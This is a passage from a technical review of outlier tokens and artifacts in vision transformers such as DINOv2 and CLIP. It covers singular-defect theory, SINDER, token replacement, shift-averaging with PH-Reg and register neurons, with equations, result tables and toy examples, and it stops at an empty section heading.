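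The team concluded that outliers contain almost no information about the image, which conflicts with the classification results of 2023. The angles alone don't settle this dispute. Two vectors of length 434 that are 5.5 degrees apart still differ by about 42 units, nearly three quarters of the length of a normal token. A linear classifier could use that difference.

A direction common to all images suggests a cause in the weights. Wang and colleagues compared the effect to the power method in linear algebra, which multiplies a vector by the same matrix repeatedly. Suppose that each layer multiplies a token's first component by 1.3 and leaves the second unchanged. A token that starts at (1, 10), pointing mostly along the second axis, reaches (190, 10) after 20 layers. It is then 19 times as long and within about 3 degrees of the first axis. A token that starts at (1, −4) ends up pointing almost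 the same way.

### Approximating a layer by a matrix

Real layers are not linear, so the team approximated each one by a matrix, assuming that the model receives only one token:

1. In the attention block, the softmax over a single token always gives a weight of 1. Only the value matrix and the output matrix remain, and both are linear.
2. Layer normalization becomes linear if one ignores the division by the standard deviation.
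3. For the nonlinear part of the MLP, the team computed the outputs for 100,000 random inputs and used least squares to find the matrix that best reproduces them.

If $A$ is the resulting matrix for attention and $C$ the one for the MLP, with $b$ and $d$ as constant offsets, the layer becomes

$$\mathrm{Layer}(x) \approx x + Ax + b + C(x + Ax + b) + d = Ex + f, \qquad E = (I + C)(I + A)$$

The product $G_i = E_i E_{i-1} \cdots E_0$ then approximates how all layers up to layer $i$ transform a token, apart from the constant offset. A singular value decomposition writes any matrix as $USV^T$. $V^T$ rotates the input, $S$ stretches it along perpendicular axes by factors called singular values, and $U$ rotates the result. The first column of $U$, the leading left singular vector, is the output direction with the greatest stretch. Wang and colleagues used this vector of $G_i$ to predict the direction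 of the outliers in layer $i$ and named such outliers singular defects.

They compared the predictions with the measured directions from layer 15 onwards, where outliers become visible. Predictions from the attention matrices alone were within 40 degrees of the measured directions after layer 19. This is far better than chance, because random directions in such a high-dimensional space are almost always close to perpendicular. Predictions from the full product $G_i$ were very close to the measured directions after layer 20.

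This theory explains the direction of the outliers but not their location. Every patch token passes through the same matrices, yet only a few become outliers, and the single-token assumption leaves out any influence between patches. *Demystifying Singular Defects in Large Language Models* (Wang, Zhang and Salzmann, 2025) found that a token's norm in a language model explodes in one layer if the token entering the MLP has a large component along the leading right singular vector, the input direction that the MLP's matrix stretches most. The paper also warned that the accumulated product can be misleading about which layers are responsible. In the language model LLaMA2-7B, layer 2 creates the long vectors and layers 3 to 30 pass them on, but in DINOv2 the norms grow gradually and the direction changes from layer to layer. Jiang and colleagues later traced the location of outliers in vision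 transformers to a few neurons.

### Training only the singular values

As a first check, Wang and colleagues capped the singular values of all linear layers in DINOv2 at 2.0, 1.5 or 1.3. Lower caps left fewer and shorter outliers, but caps that were too low seemed to corrupt the content of the feature maps. This edit needs no training, but it also weakens directions that the model needs. SINDER, short for singular defect repairing, instead learns how far to change each singular value:

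1. Run an image through the model and check the layers in order. A patch token counts as defective if its absolute cosine similarity with the predicted direction is more than four standard deviations from the image's mean.
2. Stop at the first layer with at least three defective tokens.
3. For each of these tokens, compute a target from its 3 by 3 neighbourhood. The target is a weighted average that favours the nearest patches and those least aligned with the defect direction.
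4. Use gradient descent to reduce the average distance between the defective tokens and their targets, changing only the ten layers that lead up to the defect.
5. Move on to the next image, and finish when no more than a quarter of the last 500 images needed a repair.

Starting with the first defective layer makes sense because later layers inherit its outliers. The loss only asks for smoothness, however, and a model could satisfy it by making all features bland. The team therefore kept $U$ and $V$ fixed in every weight matrix and trained only the singular values, leaving the query and key matrices alone. An experiment with looser limits shows how much this matters:

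| What the training could change | ImageNet accuracy, nearest neighbours | ADE20k mIoU |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original model) | 83.53 | 48.83 |
| Singular values and biases | 6.64 | 13.77 |
| Singular values, except queries and keys | 80.12 | 45.53 |
| The same, 15 layers at a time | 82.81 | 49.85 |
| The same, 10 layers at a time | 83.51 | 51.11 |
| The same, 5 layers at a time | 83.53 | 50.61 |

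SINDER's training used 30,000 ImageNet images without labels and took about six hours on one V100 GPU. This is light fine-tuning, so the method is not training-free. Most singular values became smaller, and the largest changes were in layers 5 to 25.

The next table compares the repaired model with the original and with the giant DINOv2 trained with registers. The CAUSE method learns to segment images from frozen features without labels.

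| Test | Original | With registers | SINDER |
|---|---|---|---|
| VOC 2012, CAUSE, mIoU | 55.8 | 48.9 | 62.9 |
| Cityscapes, CAUSE, mIoU | 31.4 | 33.3 | 35.6 |
| VOC 2012, linear probing, mIoU | 83.05 | 83.27 | 84.63 |
| ADE20k, linear probing, mIoU | 48.83 | 49.03 | 51.11 |
| NYU depth, linear layer, error | 0.370 | 0.367 | 0.337 |
| NYU depth, larger decoder, error | 0.242 | 0.234 | 0.249 |
| ImageNet, linear probing, accuracy | 86.53 | 87.10 | 86.29 |

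SINDER helped most when the next stage had no labels from which to learn to ignore bad tokens. Its advantage in depth estimation disappeared with a larger decoder, and it made image classification very slightly worse. Its lead over registers in segmentation is harder to explain, because registers also remove the outliers. Training tokens to resemble their neighbours may have smoothed the features in ways that help segmentation, apart from any effect on outliers.

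### Changing the attention of the last layer

In *Improving Image Clustering with Artifacts Attenuation via Inference-Time Attention Engineering*, Nakamura, Nozawa and colleagues (2024) did not change the model's weights. They wanted to group unlabeled images by running k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, on the CLS token. Attention sinks can harm this token because it takes much of its content from them in the last layer.

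Nakamura and colleagues located artifacts by the norms of the query vectors in the last layer. In the base-size DINOv2, these norms fell into two clear groups, and the team treated the smaller group, whose norms were unusually low, as artifacts. They chose a cutoff of 3.0 by eye and used it for nearly all the DINOv2 models and every dataset. The base-size model's output norms did not form two clear groups, and Baxevanakis and colleagues also saw no high-norm outliers in its output, so whether a model appears to have artifacts depends on where one measures.

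Before the softmax in each attention head, the repair lowers the CLS token's attention score for every artifact to the lowest score that the head gives to any patch. The softmax then distributes the freed attention among the other tokens. The repair requires a threshold for each model but no training.

For the base model, clustering accuracy rose from 75.65 to 82.76 percent on STL-10, a set of photographs in ten classes, and by less than one point on the three other datasets. The giant model, which has the most pronounced outliers in its output, gained at most half a point on any dataset. CLIP benefited more, and the accuracy of its large version rose from 47.88 to 56.94 percent on CIFAR-100. DeiT-III hardly changed. The repair also helped DINOv2 models trained with registers and reduced the CLS token's attention to those registers.

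These gains probably do not come only from removing artifacts. When the team raised the cutoff on CIFAR-100, accuracy kept improving even after all the artifacts were below it, so muting some ordinary patches also helped. The method also does not improve dense features, because it changes only what the CLS token receives and leaves the output patch tokens unchanged.

### Overwriting the outliers in CLIP

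Two later methods overwrite the patch tokens themselves. Both are for open-vocabulary segmentation, in which a user supplies class names and CLIP labels each patch with the name whose text vector is most similar to the patch's vector. Unmodified CLIP does this poorly. Bai, Liu and colleagues (2024) measured only 8.9 mIoU on COCO-Object in *Self-Calibrated CLIP for Training-Free Open-Vocabulary Segmentation*. They attribute the problem to outliers that draw attention from all over the image, which makes the other tokens too similar to each other.

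Their method finds outliers with the Local Outlier Factor, an algorithm that compares how densely packed the feature vectors are around a token and around its nearest neighbours in feature space. A token gets a high score if it lies in a sparse region while its nearest neighbours lie in dense ones. Bai and colleagues take the ten highest-scoring tokens, about 5 percent of the patches in a 224 by 224 pixel window. Just before the last layer, they replace each with the average of the surrounding patches in a 3 by 3 square of the image, leaving out any that are outliers themselves.

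Three other detection algorithms gave similar results to the Local Outlier Factor, averaging between 37.3 and 37.6 mIoU over five datasets, compared with 37.9. The Local Outlier Factor may miss outliers that closely resemble one another, because they can form a dense cluster of their own. If the cluster is larger than the number of neighbours the algorithm considers, the outliers in it look normal.

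Abnormal Token Replacement is part of a larger method by Zhou, Jiang and Zhu (2025), in *Improving Visual Discriminability of CLIP for Training-Free Open-Vocabulary Semantic Segmentation*. It uses a property of each token on its own. In CLIP's outliers, a few entries of the vector are very large and the rest are small. The Hoyer score measures this sparsity for a vector $x$ with $D$ entries:

$$\mathcal{H}(x) = \frac{\sqrt{D} - \lVert x \rVert_1 / \lVert x \rVert_2}{\sqrt{D} - 1}$$

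Here $\lVert x \rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values and $\lVert x \rVert_2$ is the ordinary length. The vector (1, 1, 1, 1) has a sum of 4 and a length of 2, so it scores 0. The vectors (1, 0, 0, 0) and (100, 0, 0, 0) both score 1. The score does not depend on a vector's overall scale, whereas a norm threshold has to match the scale of a particular model and layer.

Zhou and colleagues compared the two criteria on CLIP's base model, averaging over four datasets. Without repair, the score was 27.5 mIoU.

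| Sparsity threshold | mIoU | Norm threshold | mIoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.2 | 12 | 26.8 |
| 0.4 | 28.0 | 13 | 27.7 |
| 0.5 | 28.0 | 14 | 27.9 |
| 0.8 | 28.0 | 15 | 27.8 |
| 0.9 | 27.5 | 16 | 27.6 |

The norm and sparsity criteria are equally good at their best settings, but the sparsity threshold can be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.8 without affecting the result, while a norm threshold of 12 already makes the features worse than no repair. Lowering the sparsity threshold to 0.2, however, classes so many normal tokens as outliers that segmentation collapses. The range of good thresholds is also narrower for CLIP's large model, where the score falls from 25.9 at 0.4 to 25.3 at 0.8, compared with 25.0 without repair.

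As in Self-Calibrated CLIP, each outlier becomes the unweighted average of whichever of its eight neighbours are not outliers. Here a threshold lets the number of replacements vary with the image, whereas Self-Calibrated CLIP always replaces ten.

Both methods have components besides the token repair, but their ablations isolate its effect. The figures are average mIoU. The two teams used different sets of datasets, so the figures are comparable only within a row.

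| Source | CLIP model | Baseline | Token repair only | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues | ViT-B/16 | 36.7 | 37.9 | 41.2 |
| Zhou and colleagues | ViT-B/16 | 27.5 | 28.0 | 29.2 |
| Zhou and colleagues | ViT-L/14 | 25.0 | 25.9 | 30.1 |

Token repair accounts for about a quarter of the total gain in the first row and less than a third in the others. The baselines already include earlier changes to CLIP's last layer that reduce the problem, so the repair might add more to an unmodified model.

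### Whether neighbours can replace the lost patch

Repairing an outlier by averaging its neighbours means guessing what its own patch showed. Suppose a feature has two numbers, with (1, 0) for sky and (0, 1) for a ship.

In a uniform area of sky, all eight neighbours are (1, 0), so their average is also (1, 0) and the repaired token is exactly right. This holds even if several neighbours are outliers and the average leaves them out.

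A patch of sky at the edge of the ship's hull might have five neighbours that show sky and three that show the ship. Their average, (0.625, 0.375), is still closer to sky, so the label is correct, but its cosine similarity with sky has dropped from 1 to 0.86. If the lost patch shows a mast one patch wide, only two of its neighbours show the ship. The average is then (0.75, 0.25), so the repair labels the patch as sky and leaves a gap in the mast.

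The uniform case is probably the most common, because Darcet and colleagues and Jiang and colleagues both found outliers mainly on patches that resemble their surroundings. Bai and colleagues' experiments also support using neighbours. Replacing outliers with the average of all normal tokens in the image lowered the score from 36.7 without repair to 36.1, so the replacement has to contain local information. Neighbourhoods of 3 by 3 patches scored 37.9, slightly better than 5 by 5 (37.8) and 7 by 7 (37.6). The team suspects that the larger neighbourhoods blur the features across object boundaries.

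Detection errors make the edge case more common. Bai and colleagues' rule still replaces ten tokens in a window with fewer than ten true outliers, and the tokens least like the others may belong to a small object. The average harm seems minor, since replacing 15 tokens scored the same as replacing ten. But mIoU depends on area, so a missing mast would barely lower it. The formula also fails if all of an outlier's neighbours are also outliers, because none are left to average.

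SINDER depends less on this assumption because it uses the neighbours only as a target during training. Afterwards, the model computes each token from the image as usual, so the patch with the mast can keep its own content.

### What a late repair cannot undo

In CLIP's base model, outliers emerge in the middle layers and stay in place until the end. When a repair replaces them before the last layer, other tokens have already absorbed content from them through several rounds of attention. The replacement stops further mixing in the last layer but does not clean those tokens.

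Both CLIP teams found signs of this damage by testing how well the similarity between two patches predicts whether they belong to the same class. Bai and colleagues measured a score of 0.76 in CLIP's middle layers and 0.66 in its last layer (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Zhou and colleagues saw the same decline across the late layers but attribute it only partly to outliers. The late layers also adapt the features to text, which may reduce spatial detail too.

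The other components of the two methods address this wider loss. Self-Calibrated CLIP uses patch similarities from the middle layers to regroup the later features. Zhou and colleagues strengthen the residual stream in the late layers, weaken what attention and the MLP add to it, and regroup features using selected attention heads. In the base model, Zhou and colleagues' two components achieve 28.9 mIoU without token repair and 29.2 with it, so most of the recoverable loss was evidently in tokens that the repair does not change.

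Repairing outliers too early hurts performance. Bai and colleagues tried starting the replacement at each of the 12 layers and measured mIoU on VOC. Without repair, the score was 58.2. Replacement before the last layer raised it to 60.3, but starting one layer earlier reduced it to 22.1, and starting at layer 9 reduced it to 8.1. Zhou and colleagues also found that earlier replacement hurt performance. They suggest that the outliers act as a constant offset that later layers rely on, since outliers from different images and layers have cosine similarities above 0.98. Bai and colleagues offer the more general explanation that later layers fail on altered inputs of any kind. They support this with their finding that a change to the attention formula that works well in the last layer also severely hurt performance in earlier ones.

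Wang and colleagues found a similar result in language models. Removing the trigger component just before the layer where norms explode eliminated the long vectors, but the model's final output had an abnormal scale and the generated text was poor. SINDER can intervene in the middle layers because its training adjusts the weights gradually and also checks the later layers for defects. Without training, an early repair has to preserve whatever the later layers need from the outliers. Jiang and colleagues attempted this in 2025 by moving the outliers' activations to an extra token.

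## Averaging features over shifted and flipped copies of an image (2023 to 2025)

Averaging runs the frozen model on several shifted or flipped copies of an image, moves the features back to match the positions of their content in the original, and takes the mean at each position. This preserves what is consistent across the copies and reduces what varies. Unlike methods that repair individual tokens, averaging doesn't require deciding which tokens are bad, a step where mistakes damage good features.

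### Shifts smaller than a patch

Lao, Wu and colleagues used this procedure for a different purpose in Stochastic Resonance Transformers (SRT), released in October 2023 (*Sub-token ViT Embedding via Stochastic Resonance Transformers*, 2024). They wanted to recover detail finer than a patch, because when a patch straddles the edge of an object, its token mixes the object with the background.

The name comes from a trick in signal processing. A sensor that rounds to whole numbers always reads 2.3 as 2. If random noise of up to half a unit is added before each reading, the sensor gives 2 about 70 percent of the time and 3 about 30 percent, so the average of many readings is close to 2.3. SRT varies the position of the image under the patch grid instead:

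1. Shift the image by a few whole pixels, at most half a patch, and pad the edges.
2. Run the frozen model and take the features from any layer.
3. Enlarge the feature map to the size of the image and undo the shift.
4. Repeat for other shifts, then take the mean or median at each pixel.
5. If the next stage needs the original grid, average the result within each patch.

With shifts of up to 3 pixels, the method takes about one second per image for a small DINO model on a consumer GPU. Larger shifts gave worse results in video segmentation, which the team attributes to information lost at the image border.

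SRT improved DINOv2 at all three sizes tested. For the base model, depth error (RMSE) with a linear layer fell from 0.396 to 0.349, and ADE20k segmentation rose from 47.28 to 47.98 mIoU. Object discovery with TokenCut, tested only on DINO, rose from 68.7 to at most 69.4 on VOC 2007.

These gains probably have little to do with position artifacts. No patch moves more than half a grid cell, so a position pattern looks nearly the same in every copy and averaging doesn't remove it. Lao and colleagues also found that the averaged features differed from those of a single pass mostly along object boundaries. Plain smoothing cannot explain the improvement either. When the team enlarged a single feature map by interpolation and pooled it back, the base model's depth error with a larger decoder rose from 0.323 to 0.568.

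A later method, Ercan's *Phase Marginalization for Patch-Grid Instability in Vision Transformers* (2026), needs only four passes. It shifts the image by half a patch horizontally, vertically, both or neither, and averages the final predictions. With DINOv3 on street scenes, this raised segmentation from 52.90 to 53.53 mIoU. Sixteen passes reached only 53.58 and took 347 milliseconds per image, compared with 88 for four. Averaging the patch embeddings before the transformer would need only one full pass, but it scored 44.48 in a test where the unmodified model scored 51.94.

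The two teams disagree on whether averaging predictions is enough. Averaging them improved results on every task Ercan tested, including depth. In the depth tests by Lao and colleagues, it worsened results for four of the six combinations of model and decoder, while averaging features improved all six.

### Shifts of several patches

In May 2025, Chen, Yan and colleagues introduced Post Hoc Registers (PH-Reg) in *Vision Transformers with Self-Distilled Registers*. They aimed directly at artifacts and used much larger shifts. Their starting point was that when an image moves, its artifacts do not move by the same amount. The first half of PH-Reg, called the teacher, works without training:

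1. Take the original image and nine altered copies. Shift each copy by up to 15 percent of the image's width and height, in whole patches, and mirror it left to right with a probability of one half. Leave the gaps blank.
2. Run the frozen model on all ten.
3. Use the stored coordinates to return each feature vector to its place in the original image.
4. At each place, add up the vectors and divide by the number of copies in which that place was visible.

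The unaltered image gives every patch at least one reading. The whole process takes less than 200 milliseconds, compared with 100 to 160 seconds for DVT's optimisation.

The team justifies the shortcut with a standard result on least squares. Suppose a patch has readings $f_1, \dots, f_n$, and the task is to find the single vector $f$ with the smallest total squared distance to them. With $\bar f$ as their mean,

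$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lVert f_i - f \rVert^2 = n\,\lVert f - \bar f \rVert^2 + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \lVert f_i - \bar f \rVert^2$$

The last term does not depend on $f$, so the total is smallest when $f = \bar f$. Gradient descent on a grid with one free vector per patch would reach the same mean, but more slowly.

This argument covers only part of DVT, which fits a second grid for the position pattern at the same time. In the earlier toy example, B had a true value of 2 and readings of 7 and 2. Their mean, 4.5, has a total squared error of 12.5, while the true value has 25. Least squares therefore gives 4.5 instead of 2 unless the model has a term for the offset. In DVT's own ablation on DINOv2, that term accounted for more than half of the gain.

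### What the average removes

The next table shows four readings of a patch whose true content is 2.

| Artifact | Readings | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds 8 in one view only | 2, 2, 2, 10 | 4 | 2 |
| Adds 5 on the right side; patch seen equally on both sides | 2, 2, 7, 7 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Adds 5 on the right side; patch seen only there | 7, 7, 7, 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Adds 8 and moves with the content | 10, 10, 10, 10 | 10 | 10 |

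Averaging $n$ views shrinks an artifact that appears in only one of them to $1/n$ of its size, which may still be large. The outliers that Wang and colleagues measured in the giant DINOv2 were about 7.5 times as long as normal tokens. If a patch is an outlier in one of ten views, the outlier's contribution to the mean is still more than four fifths as long as that of the nine normal views combined. If the two contributions are perpendicular, the mean points 40 degrees away from the clean direction. The median, which SRT also allows, would be largely unaffected by the one outlier, but PH-Reg uses the mean.

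Averaging turns a position artifact into a harmless constant only if every patch is seen at every position, so that all patches receive the same average offset. PH-Reg uses ten views, which show a patch in at most ten of the 784 positions in a 448-pixel image with 16-pixel patches. How much of the artifact averaging removes then depends on the artifact's pattern. Shifts of a few patches can mostly cancel a pattern that changes sharply from one patch to the next, like the one Yang and colleagues saw in the deep layers of DINOv2, but they don't remove a slow change across the image. Mirroring can cancel a steady gradient from left to right, but not one from top to bottom, such as the weak gradient Lin and colleagues found in DINO.

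Averaging does not reduce an artifact that moves with the image content. Outlier tokens depend partly on content, since they tend to appear in uniform background such as sky. Averaging therefore helps only if a different patch of that background becomes the outlier after each shift.

The method also assumes that the model still describes the content correctly after the image is altered. *What DINO saw* tested this for DINOv2 by altering each image, moving the features back and applying a linear segmentation layer to them. Rolling the image, so that whatever leaves one side re-enters on the other, lowered the score only from 76.2 to 76.0 mIoU. Turning the image upside down lowered it to 47.6, so shifts are much safer than vertical flips. The code page for *Vision Transformers with Self-Distilled Registers* advises against mirroring images that contain text.

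The rolling result also suggests that the linear layer had learned to ignore most of the position pattern. If so, linear probing is a weak test of whether averaging removes that pattern.

### Training a copy to reproduce the average

Running the model ten times per image is too slow for many uses, so the second half of PH-Reg trains a copy of the model to produce the averaged features in one pass. This step is fine-tuning, so the finished PH-Reg model is not training-free. Lao and colleagues had tried something similar with a small DINO model. Their fine-tuned copy raised a video segmentation score from 0.617 to 0.625, while running SRT itself raised it to 0.642, so the copy achieved about a third of the gain.

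In PH-Reg, the copy, or student, starts with the original weights plus 16 randomly initialised register tokens. It receives only the unaltered image, and its output has to match the teacher's average:

$$L = 1 - \cos(\text{target}, \text{output}) + \mathrm{MSE}(\text{target}, \text{output})$$

where MSE is the mean squared error. Training changes the registers, the positional embeddings, the patch embedding layer and the last transformer layer, and leaves all other weights fixed. It uses unlabelled photographs from the Flickr30k dataset and runs for 100 epochs on four GPUs. For CLIP, the teacher also uses NACLIP, a training-free change to the last layer that makes patches attend more to their neighbours. The CLIP results therefore reflect more than averaging.

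The ablations measure the cosine similarity between the student's output and the averaged target for CLIP's base model. With one register, even the worst-matching one percent of features came closer to the target than the median feature did without registers. The benefit levelled off after four registers. Unlocking the last attention layer also helped considerably, while unlocking the patch embedding helped only in combination with later layers. In a separate test against a target averaged over 200 views, students trained with ten views had a similarity above 0.95 even for the worst-matching features, so more views would add little. These figures measure how well the student imitates the average, including any artifacts that the average still contains.

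Linear probing is a more independent check. Each cell below lists the scores for the raw model, the model with DVT's trained denoiser, and the PH-Reg student, all at base size. DFN-CLIP is a version of CLIP trained on web data that another network selected.

| Model | VOC 2012, mIoU | ADE20k, mIoU | NYU depth, RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 73.88 / 74.74 / 75.32 | 35.78 / 36.39 / 38.07 | 0.6843 / 0.6800 / 0.6746 |
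| OpenCLIP | 71.31 / 71.03 / 73.25 | 37.68 / 36.69 / 39.32 | 0.6853 / 0.6811 / 0.6784 |
| DFN-CLIP | 71.98 / 70.47 / 72.97 | 36.81 / 35.77 / 39.15 | 0.6860 / 0.6852 / 0.6768 |
| DINOv2 | 84.13 / 85.43 / 84.85 | 47.82 / 48.86 / 48.66 | 0.4566 / 0.4329 / 0.4306 |

PH-Reg improved every score in the table. It beat DVT on the three CLIP models, two of which DVT made worse at segmentation. On DINOv2, DVT was slightly ahead in segmentation. Chen and colleagues explain this by DVT's assumption that artifacts stay at fixed places, which holds for DINOv2 but much less for CLIP. Averaging over a few positions also leaves part of a fixed pattern in place, while DVT can subtract it, which is consistent with their explanation.

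CLIP's gain depends on the baseline. The team highlights improvements of 5.04 points on VOC 2012 and 3.64 on ADE20k over MaskCLIP, which, like the student, uses the value vectors of CLIP's last layer. Against CLIP's ordinary output, the gains are 1.44 and 2.29. The pattern reverses for depth, where MaskCLIP's RMSE of 0.6645 is better than the student's 0.6746, although the student has a slightly lower relative error.

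Object discovery would be a more sensitive test, but Lin and colleagues included neither averaging nor PH-Reg when they compared cleaning methods on it in November 2026.

### Short artifact vectors and the role of positional embeddings

The PH-Reg experiments showed that artifact tokens can have low norms. Chen and colleagues found that artifacts in DINOv2 and DFN-CLIP had higher norms than the surrounding patches, but those in OpenAI's CLIP and in OpenCLIP generally had lower norms. The three CLIP models have very similar training objectives, so the team suspects that details of the training process determine whether the artifacts' norms are high or low. After PH-Reg, the norms varied less in all of these models.

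This agrees with the dark spots that Yang and colleagues saw in CLIP's norm maps. It seems to conflict with the long outlier vectors that Zhou and colleagues replaced in the same CLIP model, but those vectors were tokens before the last layer, and a token that is long at that point could be short in the output.

In *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers*, Shi, Yu and Yang (2026) also separate artifacts from high norms, but they define artifacts differently. They checked whether the patch most similar to the CLS token lay inside the box around the labelled object. In OpenCLIP, it did in 39.8 percent of images. With trained registers, the high norms disappeared, but the figure fell slightly, to 37.6 percent. DINO had no high-norm tokens and still reached only 45.3 percent, compared with 71.1 percent for a convolutional network trained by the same method. A background patch can therefore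 carry information about the whole image without having a high norm.

The second finding is that positional embeddings alone do not account for the artifacts. The evidence comes from students trained with different numbers of registers, with the positional embeddings either fixed or unlocked. Registers helped a great deal even with fixed embeddings, and unlocking the embeddings helped less as the number of registers grew. If the embeddings were the only cause, adjusting them should have been enough and registers should have added little.

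The test is indirect, however, because new embeddings change only the input to the first layer and may not be able to cancel a pattern that later layers have amplified, while registers can influence every layer. Averaging has also already removed some of the position pattern from the target. The result shows that adjusting the embeddings is not enough to fix the artifacts, but it doesn't show that something else causes them. DVT's failures on OpenCLIP and DFN-CLIP, and the weak link between features and position that Yang and colleagues measured in CLIP, are separate evidence that a fixed position pattern cannot describe all artifacts.

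## Finding the neurons that create outlier tokens and redirecting them (2025)

SINDER could predict the direction of outlier tokens but not their location in the image. In June 2025, Jiang and colleagues found that a small set of MLP neurons determines which patches become outliers. They could choose where the outliers appear by overwriting these neurons' activations, without changing any weights.

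### The layer where long vectors appear

The team ran 1,000 ImageNet images through OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 and recorded the largest patch norm after every attention block and every MLP. Each of these adds its output to the same residual stream, so a sudden jump in the norm points to the component just before it. The norm jumped after the MLP of layer 6, counting from 0.

The team also tracked the largest attention weight from the CLS token to any patch. It became high only after the layer 6 MLP, which suggests that the long vectors cause the attention sinks. In the large DINOv2 model (layers 0 to 23), outliers appeared after the layer 17 MLP, and the attention maps showed artifacts from about layer 18.

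The largest norms in DINOv2 drop back down in the last layer, which makes outliers hard to tell from normal patches in the model's output. The team therefore identified the outliers after layer 22, the second-to-last.

Wang and colleagues had described norms in DINOv2 as growing gradually, which seems to conflict with a jump at a single layer. But they studied the giant model, and even in the large model, the neurons that Jiang and colleagues later edited all lie between layers 12 and 17. An outlier may therefore start to form several layers before its norm stands out.

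### A few extreme activations

An MLP can produce a very long vector through a few extreme activations or through many moderate ones that add up in the same direction. To find out which happens in OpenCLIP, the team averaged each neuron's activation in layer 6 over the 1,000 images, once for the patch with the highest norm and once for a random normal patch.

Activations on normal patches were distributed fairly symmetrically. On outliers, most were near zero, but fewer than ten neurons had consistently high activations. Layer 17 of DINOv2 gave a similar result, with fewer than 25 such neurons.

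The team then mapped the activation of individual neurons across the image. The maps matched the norm map almost perfectly, with high values at every outlier and low values elsewhere. The neurons therefore respond to outliers anywhere in the grid.

### The search algorithm

Jiang and colleagues call these neurons register neurons, because they control the tokens whose role trained registers take over. Their search algorithm takes a set of $M$ images and needs no labels or gradients:

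1. Create a table of zeros with one entry for each MLP neuron in every layer from the first up to a chosen last layer.
2. Run the model on an image and list the outlier positions, $O$, where the norm of the patch token exceeds a threshold.
3. For each neuron in the table, average its activation over the positions in $O$, divide by $M$, and add the result to the neuron's entry.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for the remaining images.
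5. Sort the neurons by their totals and return the highest ones.

For neuron $n$ in layer $l$, the total is

$$\mathrm{avg}[l,n] = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \frac{1}{|O_i|}\sum_{p \in O_i} \mathrm{activation}_{l,n}(I_i, p)$$

where $I_i$ is the $i$-th image, $O_i$ is its list of outlier positions and $|O_i|$ is the number of positions on that list. The inner average gives an image with one outlier the same weight as an image with 20. An image without outliers would require dividing by zero, so a program has to skip it.

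The user has to choose three settings for each model:

| Setting | OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 | DINOv2 ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|
| Norm threshold for outliers | 75 | 150 |
| Last layer searched | 5 | 17 |
| Number of neurons returned | 10 | 45 |

The threshold follows the approach of Darcet and colleagues, who chose theirs by eye. In OpenCLIP, the search stops at layer 5, one layer before the outliers appear. This is sufficient because changing neurons up to that layer also changes the activations in layer 6. According to the project page by Jiang and colleagues, this model has about 37,000 MLP neurons, so the ten register neurons make up less than 0.03 percent of them. For the CLIP ViT-L/14 image encoder inside the vision-language model LLaVA-Llama-3-8B, the team used 100 of roughly 100,000 neurons.

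The ranking has two weaknesses. It uses only activations on outliers, so a neuron with high activations on every patch could also rank near the top. It also ignores the length of each neuron's output direction. A neuron with an activation of 5 and an output direction of length 10 lengthens a token more than one with an activation of 20 and a direction of length 1, yet it ranks lower. The algorithm therefore yields only candidates, and the evidence that these neurons create outliers has to come from editing them.

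### Moving an outlier in a five-token example

To move the outliers to a chosen patch, the edit does the following for each register neuron:

1. Find the neuron's highest activation on any token.
2. Copy that value to the chosen patch.
3. Set the neuron's activation on all other tokens to zero.

Suppose an image has five patch tokens and the search found two register neurons. For each unit of activation, neuron 1 adds 6 to one entry of the token's vector, and neuron 2 adds 4 to the same entry. The goal is to move the outliers to patch 5.

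| | Patch 1 | Patch 2 | Patch 3 | Patch 4 | Patch 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 before | 0.1 | 20 | 0.2 | 12 | 0.1 |
| Neuron 2 before | 0 | 15 | 0.1 | 9 | 0.2 |
| Amount added before | 0.6 | 180 | 1.6 | 108 | 1.4 |
| Neuron 1 after | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Neuron 2 after | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| Amount added after | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 180 |

Before the edit, patch 2 receives 20 × 6 + 15 × 4 = 180 and patch 4 receives 12 × 6 + 9 × 4 = 108. With a threshold of 75, both are outliers. After the edit, only patch 5 is an outlier. The edit merges two outliers into one because it copies each neuron's maximum to one patch and discards the smaller peaks. To create several outliers, the user can copy the maximum to several patches.

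Patches 1 and 3 also lose their small activations. The edit would destroy any useful information these carried, but it affects only a few neurons out of tens of thousands. The code released by Jiang and colleagues offers gentler alternatives, such as setting the neuron's activations on the image patches to their mean or changing only the outliers. It can also multiply the copied maximum by a chosen factor, which is 1 by default.

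### Testing whether the neurons cause outliers

A neuron could have high activations on every outlier without causing any of them. To test for causation, Jiang and colleagues picked a random patch in each image and moved the register neurons' activations there. In the last layer of both OpenCLIP and DINOv2, the chosen patch had a high norm and drew strong attention from the CLS token, while the other patches had low norms and drew little attention. The team could also produce several outliers at once and arrange them in patterns, including a heart.

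Two control experiments in OpenCLIP ruled out simpler explanations. In the first, the team chose random neurons, matching the number of register neurons in each layer, and moved their highest activations to a random patch. The norm of that patch stayed low, so the editing procedure alone doesn't create outliers.

Register neurons have unusually high activations, so the first control did not rule out that any neuron would create an outlier if its activation were high enough. In the second control, the team gave the random neurons the highest activations of the register neurons, and the chosen patch still had a low norm. Creating an outlier therefore depends on both a high activation and the particular direction that a register neuron adds.

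The team plotted the output weights of four register neurons from layer 5 of OpenCLIP, which determine how much each neuron adds to each entry of a token's vector. The same few entries, such as 408 and 579, had large weights across the register neurons, but not across random neurons. When several register neurons are active on the same token, their contributions therefore add up in these entries, as in the five-token example. Random directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so the length of their sum grows much more slowly. Ten perpendicular vectors of length 20 add up to a vector of length about 63, while ten parallel ones add up to one of length 200.

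This also suggests why Wang and colleagues found that outliers from different images point in almost the same direction. If a fixed set of neurons creates the outliers, and each neuron always adds a vector in the same direction, the outliers should be similar whatever the image shows.

The tests show that the register neurons control where outliers appear, but not why these neurons activate on one uniform patch of sky and not another. Some activation maps in OpenCLIP match the later outliers in layers before the norms jump, so the selection starts early. Jiang and colleagues note that they studied only neurons and that attention layers or positional embeddings might also contribute.

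### Hiding written text from the model

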